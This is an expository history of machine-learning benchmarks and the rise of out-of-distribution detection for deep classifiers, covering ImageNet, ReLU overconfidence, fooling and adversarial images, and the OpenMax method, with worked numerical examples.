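Benchmarks took hold in the late 1980s, when the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) needed proof of progress from the research it funded. For decades it had given leading AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. Language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered this as "patient money", and said that people judged a system by whether it did something no machine had done before. Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

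Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, reconstruct what happened next from archives and 45 interviews, including some with the DARPA and NIST officials responsible. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA program manager, proposed holding competitions, and in 1987 another program manager, Charles Wayne, organized the first. DARPA chose the task, tested each system on recordings its makers had not seen, and ranked the systems by the share of words they got right. The winner received the grant, but everyone had to share their methods. This arrangement became known as the common task framework or, less formally, benchmarking.

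The first competition had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University sent a system built on hand-written rules about language, and the company BBN sent a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly, and the following year it won easily against more teams. The two camps had argued for years without result, and counting correct words gave them a result they had agreed in advance to accept. Everyone knew the measure was crude, since it ignored whether a word mattered to the sentence.

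Shared tests also changed researchers' daily work. Kenneth Church, a language researcher whom Hardt and Recht quote, recalled that colleagues who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

Other fields acquired shared data without a government sponsor. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began putting datasets online so that he could compare his methods with other people's. The collection became the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Researchers could now download a dataset, run a new method and compare the result with published figures, without rebuilding anyone else's system. According to Aha, Lorenza Saitta denounced the repository at a major conference in 1995 for letting researchers publish dull papers about small improvements.

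MNIST did the same for images. By February 1999 its web page listed error rates from 12% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks, with nearest-neighbor methods and support vector machines in between. These methods had little in common in theory, but anyone could compare them by their error rates. Differences at the top of the list were less reliable, because an error rate of 0.8% has a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points. The leader's advantage of 0.1 points over its closest rivals could easily have been luck.

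Benchmark rankings became more useful as the field grew. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, senior researchers described early conferences where everybody knew each other. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the field became too large for that, and benchmarks gave researchers a way to track progress without knowing each other personally.

The ImageNet competition, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017, applied the method on a far larger scale. The organizers published the training images but kept the test labels secret. Entrants could give five labels for each image, and were counted correct if the right one was among them. In 2010 the winning entry had an error of 28.2%. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, reduced the error to 15.3%, while the runner-up, which used other methods, had an error of 26.2%. On 100,000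 test images the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, so chance could not explain a gap of almost 11 points.

Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet had nearly the same design as LeCun's network of 1989. The main difference was that its makers trained it on GPUs, which let them use 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Most histories date the rise of deep learning from AlexNet's result, as does *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), which counts 2013 as the first year of the new era.

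Every image in that competition belonged to one of the listed categories, so a network that could also recognize when an image belonged to none of them would not have ranked any higher for it.

### What the rankings rewarded

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks first opened the field to new methods and then narrowed it. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods had similar accuracy, and researchers also judged them on other grounds, such as how little data they needed. Papers often included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples. Later papers mostly replaced it with a table of accuracies, with the best figure in bold.

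Koch and Peterson tested their account by searching 90,000 papers, published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018, for terms associated with five approaches to AI. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while the number on each of the other approaches stayed roughly level. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. When a paper needs a record score to be published, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best method.

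The counts show that deep learning took over, but the explanation rests mostly on the interviews. Neural networks might have displaced their rivals under any sensible measure because they worked better on problems that people cared about. Relying on one kind of method also need not lead a field to neglect a problem. Researchers could have used deep networks to study unfamiliar inputs from the start, as some did from 2016.

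Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, offer a reason why the choice of measure and the choice of method might reinforce each other. If one method is better with a thousand training examples and another is better with a million, the size of the benchmark determines which one wins. In their view, ImageNet led researchers both to adopt deep learning and to judge methods in settings with plentiful data and computing power, where deep learning does best. They add that deep learning typically compares better with other methods on accuracy than on robustness or interpretability. Researchers committed to deep networks would then have little reason to look for tests on which those networks did badly. This is a philosophical argument with one main example, and they did not measure how often researchers chose tests in this way.

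*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a related effect, in which other researchers rely mainly on benchmark scores to assess deep networks because the networks are hard to interpret, and so harder to assess by reasoning about how they work.

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the main argumentative parts of each paper line by line and recorded every quality presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and generalization in 89%. "Performance" consistently meant correctness averaged over individual predictions, all weighted equally, and the papers used words such as "success" and "progress" as synonyms for it. "Generalization" meant performing well on further datasets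 or tasks. Birhane and colleagues observe that this usage treats new data as though it will resemble the old.

These percentages are limited evidence of a focus on in-distribution accuracy, because a paper on OOD detection that reported a better AUROC would also count as valuing performance. Since the sample combines papers from before and after 2012, the overall figures also can't show whether ImageNet strengthened the emphasis on performance. How the papers defined performance is more informative, because an average over predictions on familiar data doesn't measure how a model handles unfamiliar inputs.

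In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how far researchers relied on the same datasets, using data from 2015 to 2020 from Papers With Code, a website that logged benchmark results. For each of 133 tasks, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. If 100 papers on a task used five datasets 58, 20, 10, 8 and 4 times, the coefficient would be 0.60, which was the median across tasks by 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, they estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 in five years. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

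Koch and colleagues also found that in more than half of the computer vision tasks, at least 71.9% of the papers that used a dataset took one made for a different task. They regard some of this as healthy, because a benchmark can coordinate researchers only if many of them use it, and large datasets are expensive to make. But they worry that a borrowed dataset may not fit the new problem. They also warn that a classifier that scores well on held-out data may have learned a shortcut that works only on that dataset, rather than the right features.

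*A Critical Analysis of Metrics Used for Measuring Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,298 benchmark datasets on the same website and found that 77.2% had results for only one metric. Accuracy was the most common metric, appearing on 38% of the datasets, and on 83.1% of those it appeared alone. So for nearly a third of all the benchmarks, accuracy was the only metric the site recorded. Volunteers entered many of these results and may have left out secondary figures, so the papers themselves probably reported more metrics.

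Accuracy, like the MNIST rankings, also ignores how confident a classifier was in its mistakes. Blagec and colleagues mention an old alternative, the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 0 or 1. If a cat-dog classifier labels a cat "dog", the squared difference is 0.30 at a confidence of 0.55 and 0.98 at a confidence of 0.99. If the field had ranked classifiers by Brier score, researchers would have had a reason to care about confidence much earlier. But a Brier score computed only on cats and dogs still wouldn't measure how confident the classifier is when it is shown an airplane.

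Recent critics describe much the same incentives. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with AI evaluation, relays the monoculture argument. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should Be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, writes that researchers still judge empirical work mainly by its effect on a single score on a well-known test set. This is one author's assessment, but it is consistent with the earlier counts.

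### Why detection fitted the system badly

An accuracy benchmark needs samples from only one distribution, which the training data already determines. A detection benchmark also needs out-of-distribution inputs, which could be anything else, such as noise, house numbers, airplanes, X-rays or cartoons of cats. Researchers can measure a detector's AUROC on house numbers precisely, but the result applies only to house numbers. To combine results from several sources, they have to decide how much each should count.

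Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 99% on noise and 80% on photographs of unfamiliar objects, while detector B has 90% and 88%. If noise and photographs count equally, A averages 89.5% and B averages 89%. If photographs count twice as much, B leads by 88.7% to 86.3%. More test data cannot settle which weighting is right. Smyth had faced the same difficulty with antenna faults when choosing a density for data that nobody had seen.

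Researchers also had no settled metric for out-of-distribution detection. AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 can rank detectors differently. Blagec and colleagues found that papers often reported an "area under the curve" without specifying which curve.

The way people built classification datasets made matters worse. To make ImageNet, the organizers collected candidate images from web searches, paid people to check whether each one showed the intended object, and discarded those that did not. This filtering was necessary for training a classifier, but it removed the images most useful for testing rejection.

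In 2014, a researcher who wanted to improve image classification already had a dataset, a metric and a list of scores to beat. Anyone working on detecting unfamiliar inputs to deep networks had to choose those inputs, defend a metric, and also run the competing methods, since nobody had published comparable results. Reviewers could dispute each of those choices.

Some evaluations overcame these obstacles. From 1996 NIST ran regular evaluations of speaker recognition, in which systems had to reject recordings of the wrong person, and scored them by a weighted sum of misses and false acceptances. The 2002 watch-list test for face recognition also included people who were not on the list. The common task method could therefore test rejection when a sponsor needed it and was willing to specify what the system should reject, but general image classification seems to have had no such sponsor.

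The evidence that the reward system discouraged research on unfamiliar inputs is weaker than the evidence for the rise of accuracy itself. Officials who set up the DARPA competitions have described their motives, and the use of few datasets and single metrics can be counted, at least for recent years. None of this work, however, set out to measure such research. The claim is a plausible inference from how the system worked, but researchers may also have thought the problem less urgent, or assumed that better classifiers would solve it.

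### The case for putting accuracy first

It was reasonable to consider out-of-distribution detection less urgent while classifiers still made many mistakes on familiar images. Suppose that one image in a hundred fits none of the known classes. A classifier with the 28% error of the 2010 ImageNet winner would make about 28 mistakes on the other 99 images, so even a perfect detector could remove only a small share of the errors. At 5% error, a classifier would still make about five mistakes on familiar images for every unfamiliar image. At the 1.69% error of Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network, it would make fewer than two. On this reasoning, detection becomes a priority only once accuracy is high, which is roughly when deep learning researchers took it up.

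The argument depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how much damage they do. It fails for Dietterich's stream samples, where unfamiliar inputs were plentiful. But ImageNet researchers were building general-purpose classifiers, and one that was wrong about a quarter of ordinary photographs would have been of little use, however well it recognized unfamiliar inputs.

Benchmarks also got researchers to take deep learning seriously. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and says minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark that people broadly understood. Wilson thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without ImageNet. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with publication counts after 2012. If Wilson is right,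 the ImageNet contest, which gave no credit for rejecting inputs, also led to the classifiers that later needed out-of-distribution detectors.

By 2017, researchers were openly disputing the field's reliance on test results. That year, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award at NeurIPS, compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why its methods worked. LeCun replied that it made no sense to ignore methods that work better in practice just because theory has not caught up. This was a fair defense of deep learning on familiar inputs, but a weaker one on unfamiliar inputs, because almost all the evidence that the methods worked came from tests that excluded them.

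Hardt takes seriously critics' complaints that fixed test sets narrow research and that scores often fail to carry over to the real world, but still describes the deep learning revolution as a triumph for benchmarks. Both views can be right, since a measure can be very good for choosing between classifiers and still not reveal a serious weakness they all share.

### Researchers who studied changing inputs

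Some researchers questioned the shared-distribution assumption before deep learning became dominant. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to identify which of twelve well-known image datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. If every dataset had been a fair sample of the visual world, it should have done little better than guessing. Each dataset evidently had a recognizable style, and a system trained on one could learn that style along with the objects.

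They then trained systems to recognize cars and people on one dataset and tested them on others. Performance usually fell, often by a large amount, even though the task was the same. A good score on one dataset was therefore a poor guide to performance on another.

One of Torralba and Efros's experiments came close to OOD detection. A car recognizer learns from pictures with and without cars, and those without cars usually come from the same dataset. They added pictures without cars from other datasets to the test, and some of the recognizers performed noticeably worse because they mistook unfamiliar scenes for cars. Torralba and Efros presented this as a flaw in how datasets represent the rest of the world and recommended more varied negative examples. They did not propose a score that a classifier could use to flag such pictures itself.

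Statisticians and machine learning researchers had studied the wider problem under the name of dataset shift, the title of a 2009 collection edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. A standard remedy, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira analyzed in 2000, is to weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x), where P is the training distribution and Q is the one the classifier will face. If night-time photographs of pets will be twice as common in use as in training, each one counts double during training. The classifier then minimizes its expected error on Q, even though every labeled example came from P.

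The method assumes that P(x) is above zero wherever Q(x) is, and that the correct label for a given input stays the same. Both conditions can hold for pets photographed at night, but the method doesn't help with airplanes, because the training set contains no airplanes to weight and the classifier has no correct label for them.

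## Why neural classifiers are confident about unfamiliar inputs

A cat-dog classifier has to divide all its probability between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows an airplane. It could still express uncertainty by assigning 0.5 to each class, and a confidence threshold would then easily catch the airplane. In practice it often assigns almost all the probability to one class, because of how softmax treats logits and how neural networks extrapolate beyond their training data.

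### From logits to confidence

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when softmax divides by the total. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 therefore give the same probabilities as logits of 4, 1 and 0, with about 0.94 for the top class. If an image resembles none of the classes and all its logits are low, softmax discards the information that they are low.

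The differences themselves have a large effect, because softmax exponentiates them. With two classes and a gap of g between their logits, the top class gets a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.73, a gap of 3 gives 0.95, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. The gap required for a given confidence grows slowly with the number of classes. If all the other logits are equal, the top logit reaches a confidence of 0.99 with a gap of 4.6 for two classes, 6.8 for ten, and 11.5 for a thousand.

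In the earlier one-measurement example, suppose cats now average −1 and dogs 1, still with a standard deviation of 1. The correct logit gap at measurement x is then 2x. The classifier labels a typical dog, at x = 1, "dog" with a confidence of 0.88, but it also labels an airplane at x = 10 "dog", with a confidence above 0.99999999.

Training doesn't correct this because, as Bishop had noted, it barely constrains a network where there are no examples. Two networks could have exactly the same training error even if, beyond the last training animal, one network's gap keeps rising and the other's falls back to zero. Which one training produces depends on the network's components, and the usual components lead to a gap that keeps rising.

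### Far from the training data

Most image networks of the 2010s used rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). For any image, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the pixel values. The network as a function therefore consists of a finite number of linear pieces, joined at their edges.

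Even a network whose confidence starts to fall as x grows eventually becomes overconfident. Suppose the gap is 2x up to x = 6, where another ReLU switches on and subtracts 3(x − 6).

| Measurement | Logit gap | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | dog | 0.999994 |
| 10 | 8 | dog | 0.9997 |
| 18 | 0 | tie | 0.5 |
| 30 | −12 | cat | 0.999994 |

The gap shrinks after 6, reaches zero at 18, and then grows again in favor of "cat". The confidence would stay below 1 only if the slope after the last bend were exactly zero, and ordinary training does not push it there.

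Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the general result. Their theorem requires that no linear piece of the network has identical weights for two classes. Then, for almost any image x, there is a class k for which

lim_{α→∞} e^(f_k(αx)) / Σ_r e^(f_r(αx)) = 1.

Here f_r is the logit of class r, and αx is the image with every pixel value multiplied by α. For almost any image, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100% as α grows.

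The proof follows the image as α grows, which traces a straight ray outward from the all-zero image. Each linear piece covers a convex region, meaning that a straight line between two points of the region never leaves it. A ray that has left a region therefore can't return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point on, the logit of class r is

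f_r(αx) = α⟨v_r, x⟩ + a_r,

where v_r contains the weights for class r in that region, ⟨v_r, x⟩ is the sum of the pixel values multiplied by those weights, and a_r is a constant. Because the weights differ between classes, one class has the largest ⟨v_r, x⟩ for almost every x. Its lead over each of the others grows in proportion to α, and the exponential drives their probabilities to zero.

Some simple repairs fail for the same reason. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant, only makes the gaps between logits grow more slowly. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because these inputs get the highest confidence.

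Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave differently. Each unit responds to inputs near one stored point, and its response falls toward zero with distance. Hein and colleagues proved that the predicted probability of each of K classes approaches 1/K as an input gets farther from all the training points. So using softmax doesn't inevitably cause overconfidence far from the data.

### What the theorem leaves out

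Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and so an image can't be scaled indefinitely. They tested scaling on images by multiplying the pixel values of random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then lowered any values above the maximum to the maximum, which made the images valid again. Each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

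These images are unusual, however, because multiplying uniform noise by 28 and clipping it to the valid pixel range sets about 96% of the values to full brightness, leaving an almost white image with a few darker specks. A photograph of an airplane is not far from the training data in its pixel values, which are in the same range as those of a cat photograph.

Hein and colleagues also measured average confidence on more ordinary images. They compared a standard CIFAR-10 network with two that had also trained on noise. One was trained to assign equal probability to every class on noise images. The other was trained to do the same on the most confidently classified image that a search could find near each noise image.

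| Test images | Standard network | Trained on noise | Trained on the worst nearby noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The standard network was less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but its confidence was still far above the 10% that an even split would give. Its confidence carried some useful information, which the maximum softmax probability detector relies on, and gave an AUROC of about 85% as a detection score on both house numbers and CIFAR-100. On the altered noise, the AUROC was 3.5%, because the network was more confident on almost every such image than on the familiar photographs.

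Training on noise made the networks much less confident on house numbers without raising their test error, but it did not reduce their confidence on CIFAR-100 images. The growth of logits far from the data is therefore probably not the main reason for overconfidence on photographs of unfamiliar objects. Such photographs share colors, textures and shapes with the training images, and a network can respond to these features even when the rest of the object is unfamiliar. Dietterich later developed this idea as the "familiarity hypothesis". In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that networks were often overconfident on familiar images too.

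The additional training also did not remove the behavior the theorem describes. The second of the two noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks still reached 99.9% confidence when noise was scaled by a median factor of 45.

### Fooling images and "rubbish" inputs

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had demonstrated the failure four years before this proof, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They searched for images that a network would classify with high confidence, using a copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet and a version of LeNet trained on MNIST. They had hoped the images would be recognizable, but most were not.

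Their search imitated evolution. It stored the highest-scoring image for each class, repeatedly picked one of these at random, altered it, and ran the result through the classifier. If the altered image scored higher than the current best for any class, it replaced that image. One version of the search started from random noise and changed individual pixels. The other altered a small network that computed each pixel's color from its position. This produced images with symmetries and repeated patterns.

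On MNIST, the pixel-based and pattern-based versions of the search both produced images that the network labeled as digits with 99.99% confidence, though none looked like digits to a person. Both were less successful on ImageNet. After 20,000 rounds of changing individual pixels, the network's median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.6%, although it reached at least 99% for 45 classes. The pattern-based version reached a median of 88.1% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for natural photographs. A third method, which followed the gradient of the network's output to increase the probability of a chosen class, produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence.

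The patterns often shared visual features with the class. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" image combined the blue of water with orange. Nguyen and colleagues explained that the search only had to produce features that distinguish one class from the others, and could leave out the rest of the object's appearance. The region of possible images that a classifier assigns to a class can be much larger than the region that real examples occupy. The group suggested that a model of the input density, p(x), might expose such images, as Bishop had proposed twenty years earlier, but wrote that the density models of the time could not handle images as large as ImageNet's.

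Nguyen and colleagues also added the fooling images to the training set under a new label, retrained the network, and ran the search again. On MNIST this made no difference, even after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet it reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also assigned the new label to 45 of 70 recognizable pictures that people had made with the same pattern-generating method. It had evidently learned to recognize images from that method, not to reject unfamiliar images in general. Bromley and Denker's rubbish training for digit readers had the same weakness.

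A search for failures can show that they exist but not how common they are, so the fooling images might have been rare exceptions that a classifier would never meet by chance. Within weeks, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) addressed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by testing classifiers on random noise. They gave 10,000 noise images to several classifiers trained on MNIST and counted a mistake whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. Their main network was a maxout network, which is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network.

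| Classifier | Mistakes on noise | Average confidence in mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression, which has no hidden layers | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | none |

The separate outputs did not have to sum to one, so the second network could output "no" for all ten digits. It still made mistakes on about two-thirds of the images, so softmax was only part of the problem. The problem didn't depend on depth either, because softmax regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use, was also wrong more than half the time.

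Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these mistakes to linearity, since the output of a linear function keeps growing with distance from the data. Their noise suited this explanation especially well because they drew each pixel value from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which put about two-thirds of the values outside the 0 to 1 range of MNIST images. Hein and colleagues later tested an MNIST network on smoothed noise that stayed within this range, and its average confidence was only 46%. The networks and training also differed, but a network's confidence on noise clearly depends on the type of noise used.

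Goodfellow and colleagues used the same explanation for adversarial examples, which are very close to the training data. If a network is almost linear there too, many tiny changes to pixels can add up to a large change in the output. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by computing exactly where networks bend along a line between two inputs. The networks were markedly non-linear even within small changes to an image, and more so in adversarial directions than in random ones. This is a serious problem for the linear explanation of adversarial examples, but not for the explanation of distant inputs, because Hein's proof depends only on how a network behaves after the last bend.

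The RBF network scored perfectly on noise, but when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep versions, every one that resisted adversarial changes had a high training error. Units that respond only near a stored point generalize badly. ReLUs and similar units had become popular because their nearly linear behavior makes networks easy to train, and testing on data from the training distribution did not reveal the harm this behavior caused on inputs from outside that distribution.

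Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network that made no mistakes on random noise and was just as accurate on digits, although a small deliberate change to the noise still fooled it. They called it unfortunate that this training, unlike training on adversarial examples, did not significantly reduce test error. This is a single remark in an appendix, but it fits a field that valued improvements mainly for their effect on accuracy.

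### How the failure became a research problem

Dietterich's stream-insect classifier was unusable on ordinary field samples, despite its reported accuracy of about 90%. (That figure may be too high, as one of the team's classifiers scored 74% on the same 54 groups in 2011.) This failure was harder to dismiss as a curiosity than fooling images, which nobody expects a camera to produce. Dietterich made it a central example in his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

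In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) explained that his team had trained the classifier only to separate the 54 groups because this usually gives higher accuracy than modeling each group. Leaves, twigs and unknown species sometimes fell near the boundaries between groups and got low confidence, but rejecting low-confidence images still left an equal error rate of more than 20%.

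Suppose that 500 images show insects from the 54 groups and another 500 show something else. If both error rates are 20%, the system accepts 400 of the first set and 100 of the second. A fifth of the final count is then wrong, even if the classifier never confuses two known groups, and such a count could mislead scientists about pollution.

An earlier experiment produced similar figures, reported in more detail. In *Automated processing and identification of benthic invertebrate samples*, Lytle, Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues (2010) trained a system on nine groups of stoneflies and tested it on those and ten other kinds of invertebrate. It identified 94.5% of the stonefly images correctly when the test contained only stoneflies. When the other invertebrates were included, the equal error rates in three runs were 20.6%, 20.1% and 23.2%. At a stricter threshold, the system rejected about 90%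 of the other invertebrates but also 39% of the stoneflies.

This system classified images with random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, rather than a neural network. It used a separate statistical model for rejection, fitted to features that the stoneflies had in common. Its results suggest that softmax and ReLUs were not the only cause of the difficulty. The unfamiliar animals were often very similar to the familiar ones, and even a model built to reject them missed a fifth.

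In his address, Dietterich presented the insect problem as part of a wider one. He argued that AI was moving into self-driving cars, surgery and power grids, where mistakes could kill people, and that no system could have a complete model of the world. He therefore called for methods that could cope with "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world that a system's model leaves out. One of the eight ideas in the address was to detect that a model is inadequate before acting on its output. In the design his group was testing, an anomaly detector examined each input first and passed only familiar ones to the classifier.

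In an early experiment, the group trained a detector on the letters A and B from a standard dataset and tested whether it could recognize C to Z as new. The detector did better than a method based on the classifier's own confidence, but it had to reject half of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters.

In June 2016, a few months after the address, Dario Amodei and colleagues discussed the same failure in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which proposed five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. Some of them had seen it in speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings performed very badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their wrong answers. They worried most about confident errors because these bypass human checks. If a medical classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, nobody flags the case for a doctor to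 review. A safety check that relies on machine learning can fail in the same way, without warning.

Amodei and colleagues argued that a system trained on one distribution and then used on another should often perform well on the new one, which is OOD generalization. It should also detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. This second requirement is close to OOD detection, but it concerns the system's errors rather than where an input came from.

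They were skeptical of the existing remedies. Reweighting the training data assumes that the same input would get the same label in the new distribution. Nobody can check this without labels from that distribution, so the method can fail without anyone noticing. They saw more promise in estimating a model's error rate on new data without any labels. This can work even when the new data look nothing like the old, because the estimate then only has to be high. However, it gives an error rate for a whole set of inputs, and a doctor using a model to read scans needs to know whether its prediction for a particular scan is reliable.

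They also considered what a system should do after it recognizes an unfamiliar situation. It can ask a person, but there may be no time, and it may be unclear what to ask. A robot could gather more information, for example by moving closer to someone speaking in a noisy room. They described this question as mostly unexplored.

One proposed first experiment was to train a leading speech recognizer on a standard dataset and require its confidence to be well calibrated on other test sets, such as noisy or accented speech, without making it worse on the original data. This is stricter than requiring a good detector, because a recognizer that gets 60% of the words right in a noisy room must also have an average confidence of about 60% there.

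## The first detectors for deep classifiers: OpenMax and maximum softmax probability

In November 2015, *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) proposed a way for a trained deep network to answer "unknown". Bendale and Boult called the method OpenMax because it replaces softmax, and presented it the following June at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

Bendale and Boult started from the fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had produced a year earlier. AlexNet labeled many of those images with near-total confidence, so a rule that rejects low-confidence answers would accept them. They wrote that this rule rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes, following the older distinction between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection.

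### How OpenMax works

Softmax uses only the differences between logits, but the full list of logits, 1,000 in AlexNet, contains more information. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for "hammerhead" and for great white sharks, other large fish and whales, while those for dogs and baseballs stay low. Bendale and Boult hypothesized that most classes have a fairly consistent pattern of this kind. An unfamiliar image might have its highest logit at "hammerhead" without the rest of the pattern.

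OpenMax needs the training images but doesn't retrain the network. For each class, it averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then measures the distance of each of those images from the average and fits a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. Statisticians use this distribution for extreme values, because the largest values in a big sample tend to follow one of a few known curves whatever the rest of the sample looks like. The fitted curve gives

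W(d) = 1 − e^(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

for distances d above τ, and zero for shorter ones. The numbers τ, λ and κ come from the fit, and each class has its own, since some classes vary more than others. OpenMax treats W(d) as the probability that an image at distance d is an outlier for the class.

Suppose that dogs average a "dog" logit of 16 and a "cat" logit of −4, and that fitting the most distant training dogs gives τ = 8, λ = 2 and κ = 2. An airplane gets logits of 8 and 2. The gap of 6 gives "dog" a softmax probability of 0.998. But the airplane's logits are 10 units from the dog average (8 on one axis and 6 on the other), so W is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63.

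OpenMax then moves that share of the "dog" logit to a new class, "unknown". Here it moves 5.06 of the 8 units, which leaves logits of 5.06 for "unknown", 2.94 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". Softmax over the three gives "unknown" a probability of 0.86 and "dog" 0.10. A dog image with logits near the average has a W of zero, so none of its "dog" logit moves and its confidence barely changes.

With 1,000 classes, OpenMax adjusts the top ten. If v is the logit of one of those classes, the class keeps v(1 − wW), and "unknown" collects the wvW taken from each. The weight w falls from 0.9 for the top class to 0 for the tenth. (The paper's algorithm prints the exponential where its text describes the Weibull probability, which is one minus the exponential. Taken literally, the printed formula would shrink the logits of typical images and spare those of distant ones.)

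OpenMax rejects an image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold, as in Chow's rule. Bendale and Boult kept the threshold because a small or partly familiar object can produce weak logits that are still too close to a class average to count as outliers.

Boult had helped define open space risk in 2013, and the OpenMax paper proves that the method limits it. Softmax confidence keeps rising as the top logit grows, whereas OpenMax stops accepting images once their logits are far enough from the class averages. However, the guarantee applies to distances between logits, not images, so OpenMax accepts an airplane as a dog if the network gives it the logits of a typical dog.

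### The ImageNet test

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a publicly available copy of AlexNet that classified about 57% of ImageNet images correctly. They used 80,000 test images, of which 50,000 were validation images from the 2012 ImageNet competition. Another 15,000 came from 360 categories that the organizers had used in 2010 but dropped by 2012, so the network had never trained on them. The last 15,000 were fooling images.

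They scored each system with the F-measure,

F = 2C / (2C + M + U),

where C is the number of validation images classified correctly, M the number misclassified, and U the number of unfamiliar or fooling images accepted. A network with 57% accuracy that never rejects anything scores about 0.53. OpenMax scored 0.595. The 1-vs-set machine, the earlier open set method with two parallel planes, scored only 0.407 when they applied it to the same logits.

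By Bendale and Boult's count, OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the network alone, and 3,450 more than softmax with its best confidence threshold. The second figure, 4.3% of the test set, is the fairer comparison. They noted that OpenMax rejected fooling images much better than photographs of unfamiliar classes, so much of the gain probably came from the fooling images. The search that produced those images had raised the score of one class without adjusting the scores of related classes, which OpenMax also checks. They argued that an image designed to get past OpenMax would have to match the other 999 scores too, but they did not try to make one.

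Photographs from unfamiliar categories often produce activation patterns typical of a familiar one. Subway trains, for example, were not among the 2012 categories but look very much like streetcars, which were. Softmax labeled one photograph of a subway train "streetcar" with a confidence of 0.52, and OpenMax raised this to 0.64. OpenMax also rejected some images from familiar categories, including a mushroom that softmax had identified correctly with a confidence of 0.999.

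Some rejections of familiar images were more useful. One training photograph labeled "agama", a kind of lizard, also showed a jeep, and its logits matched neither class. OpenMax rejected the whole photograph but accepted separate crops of the lizard and the jeep.

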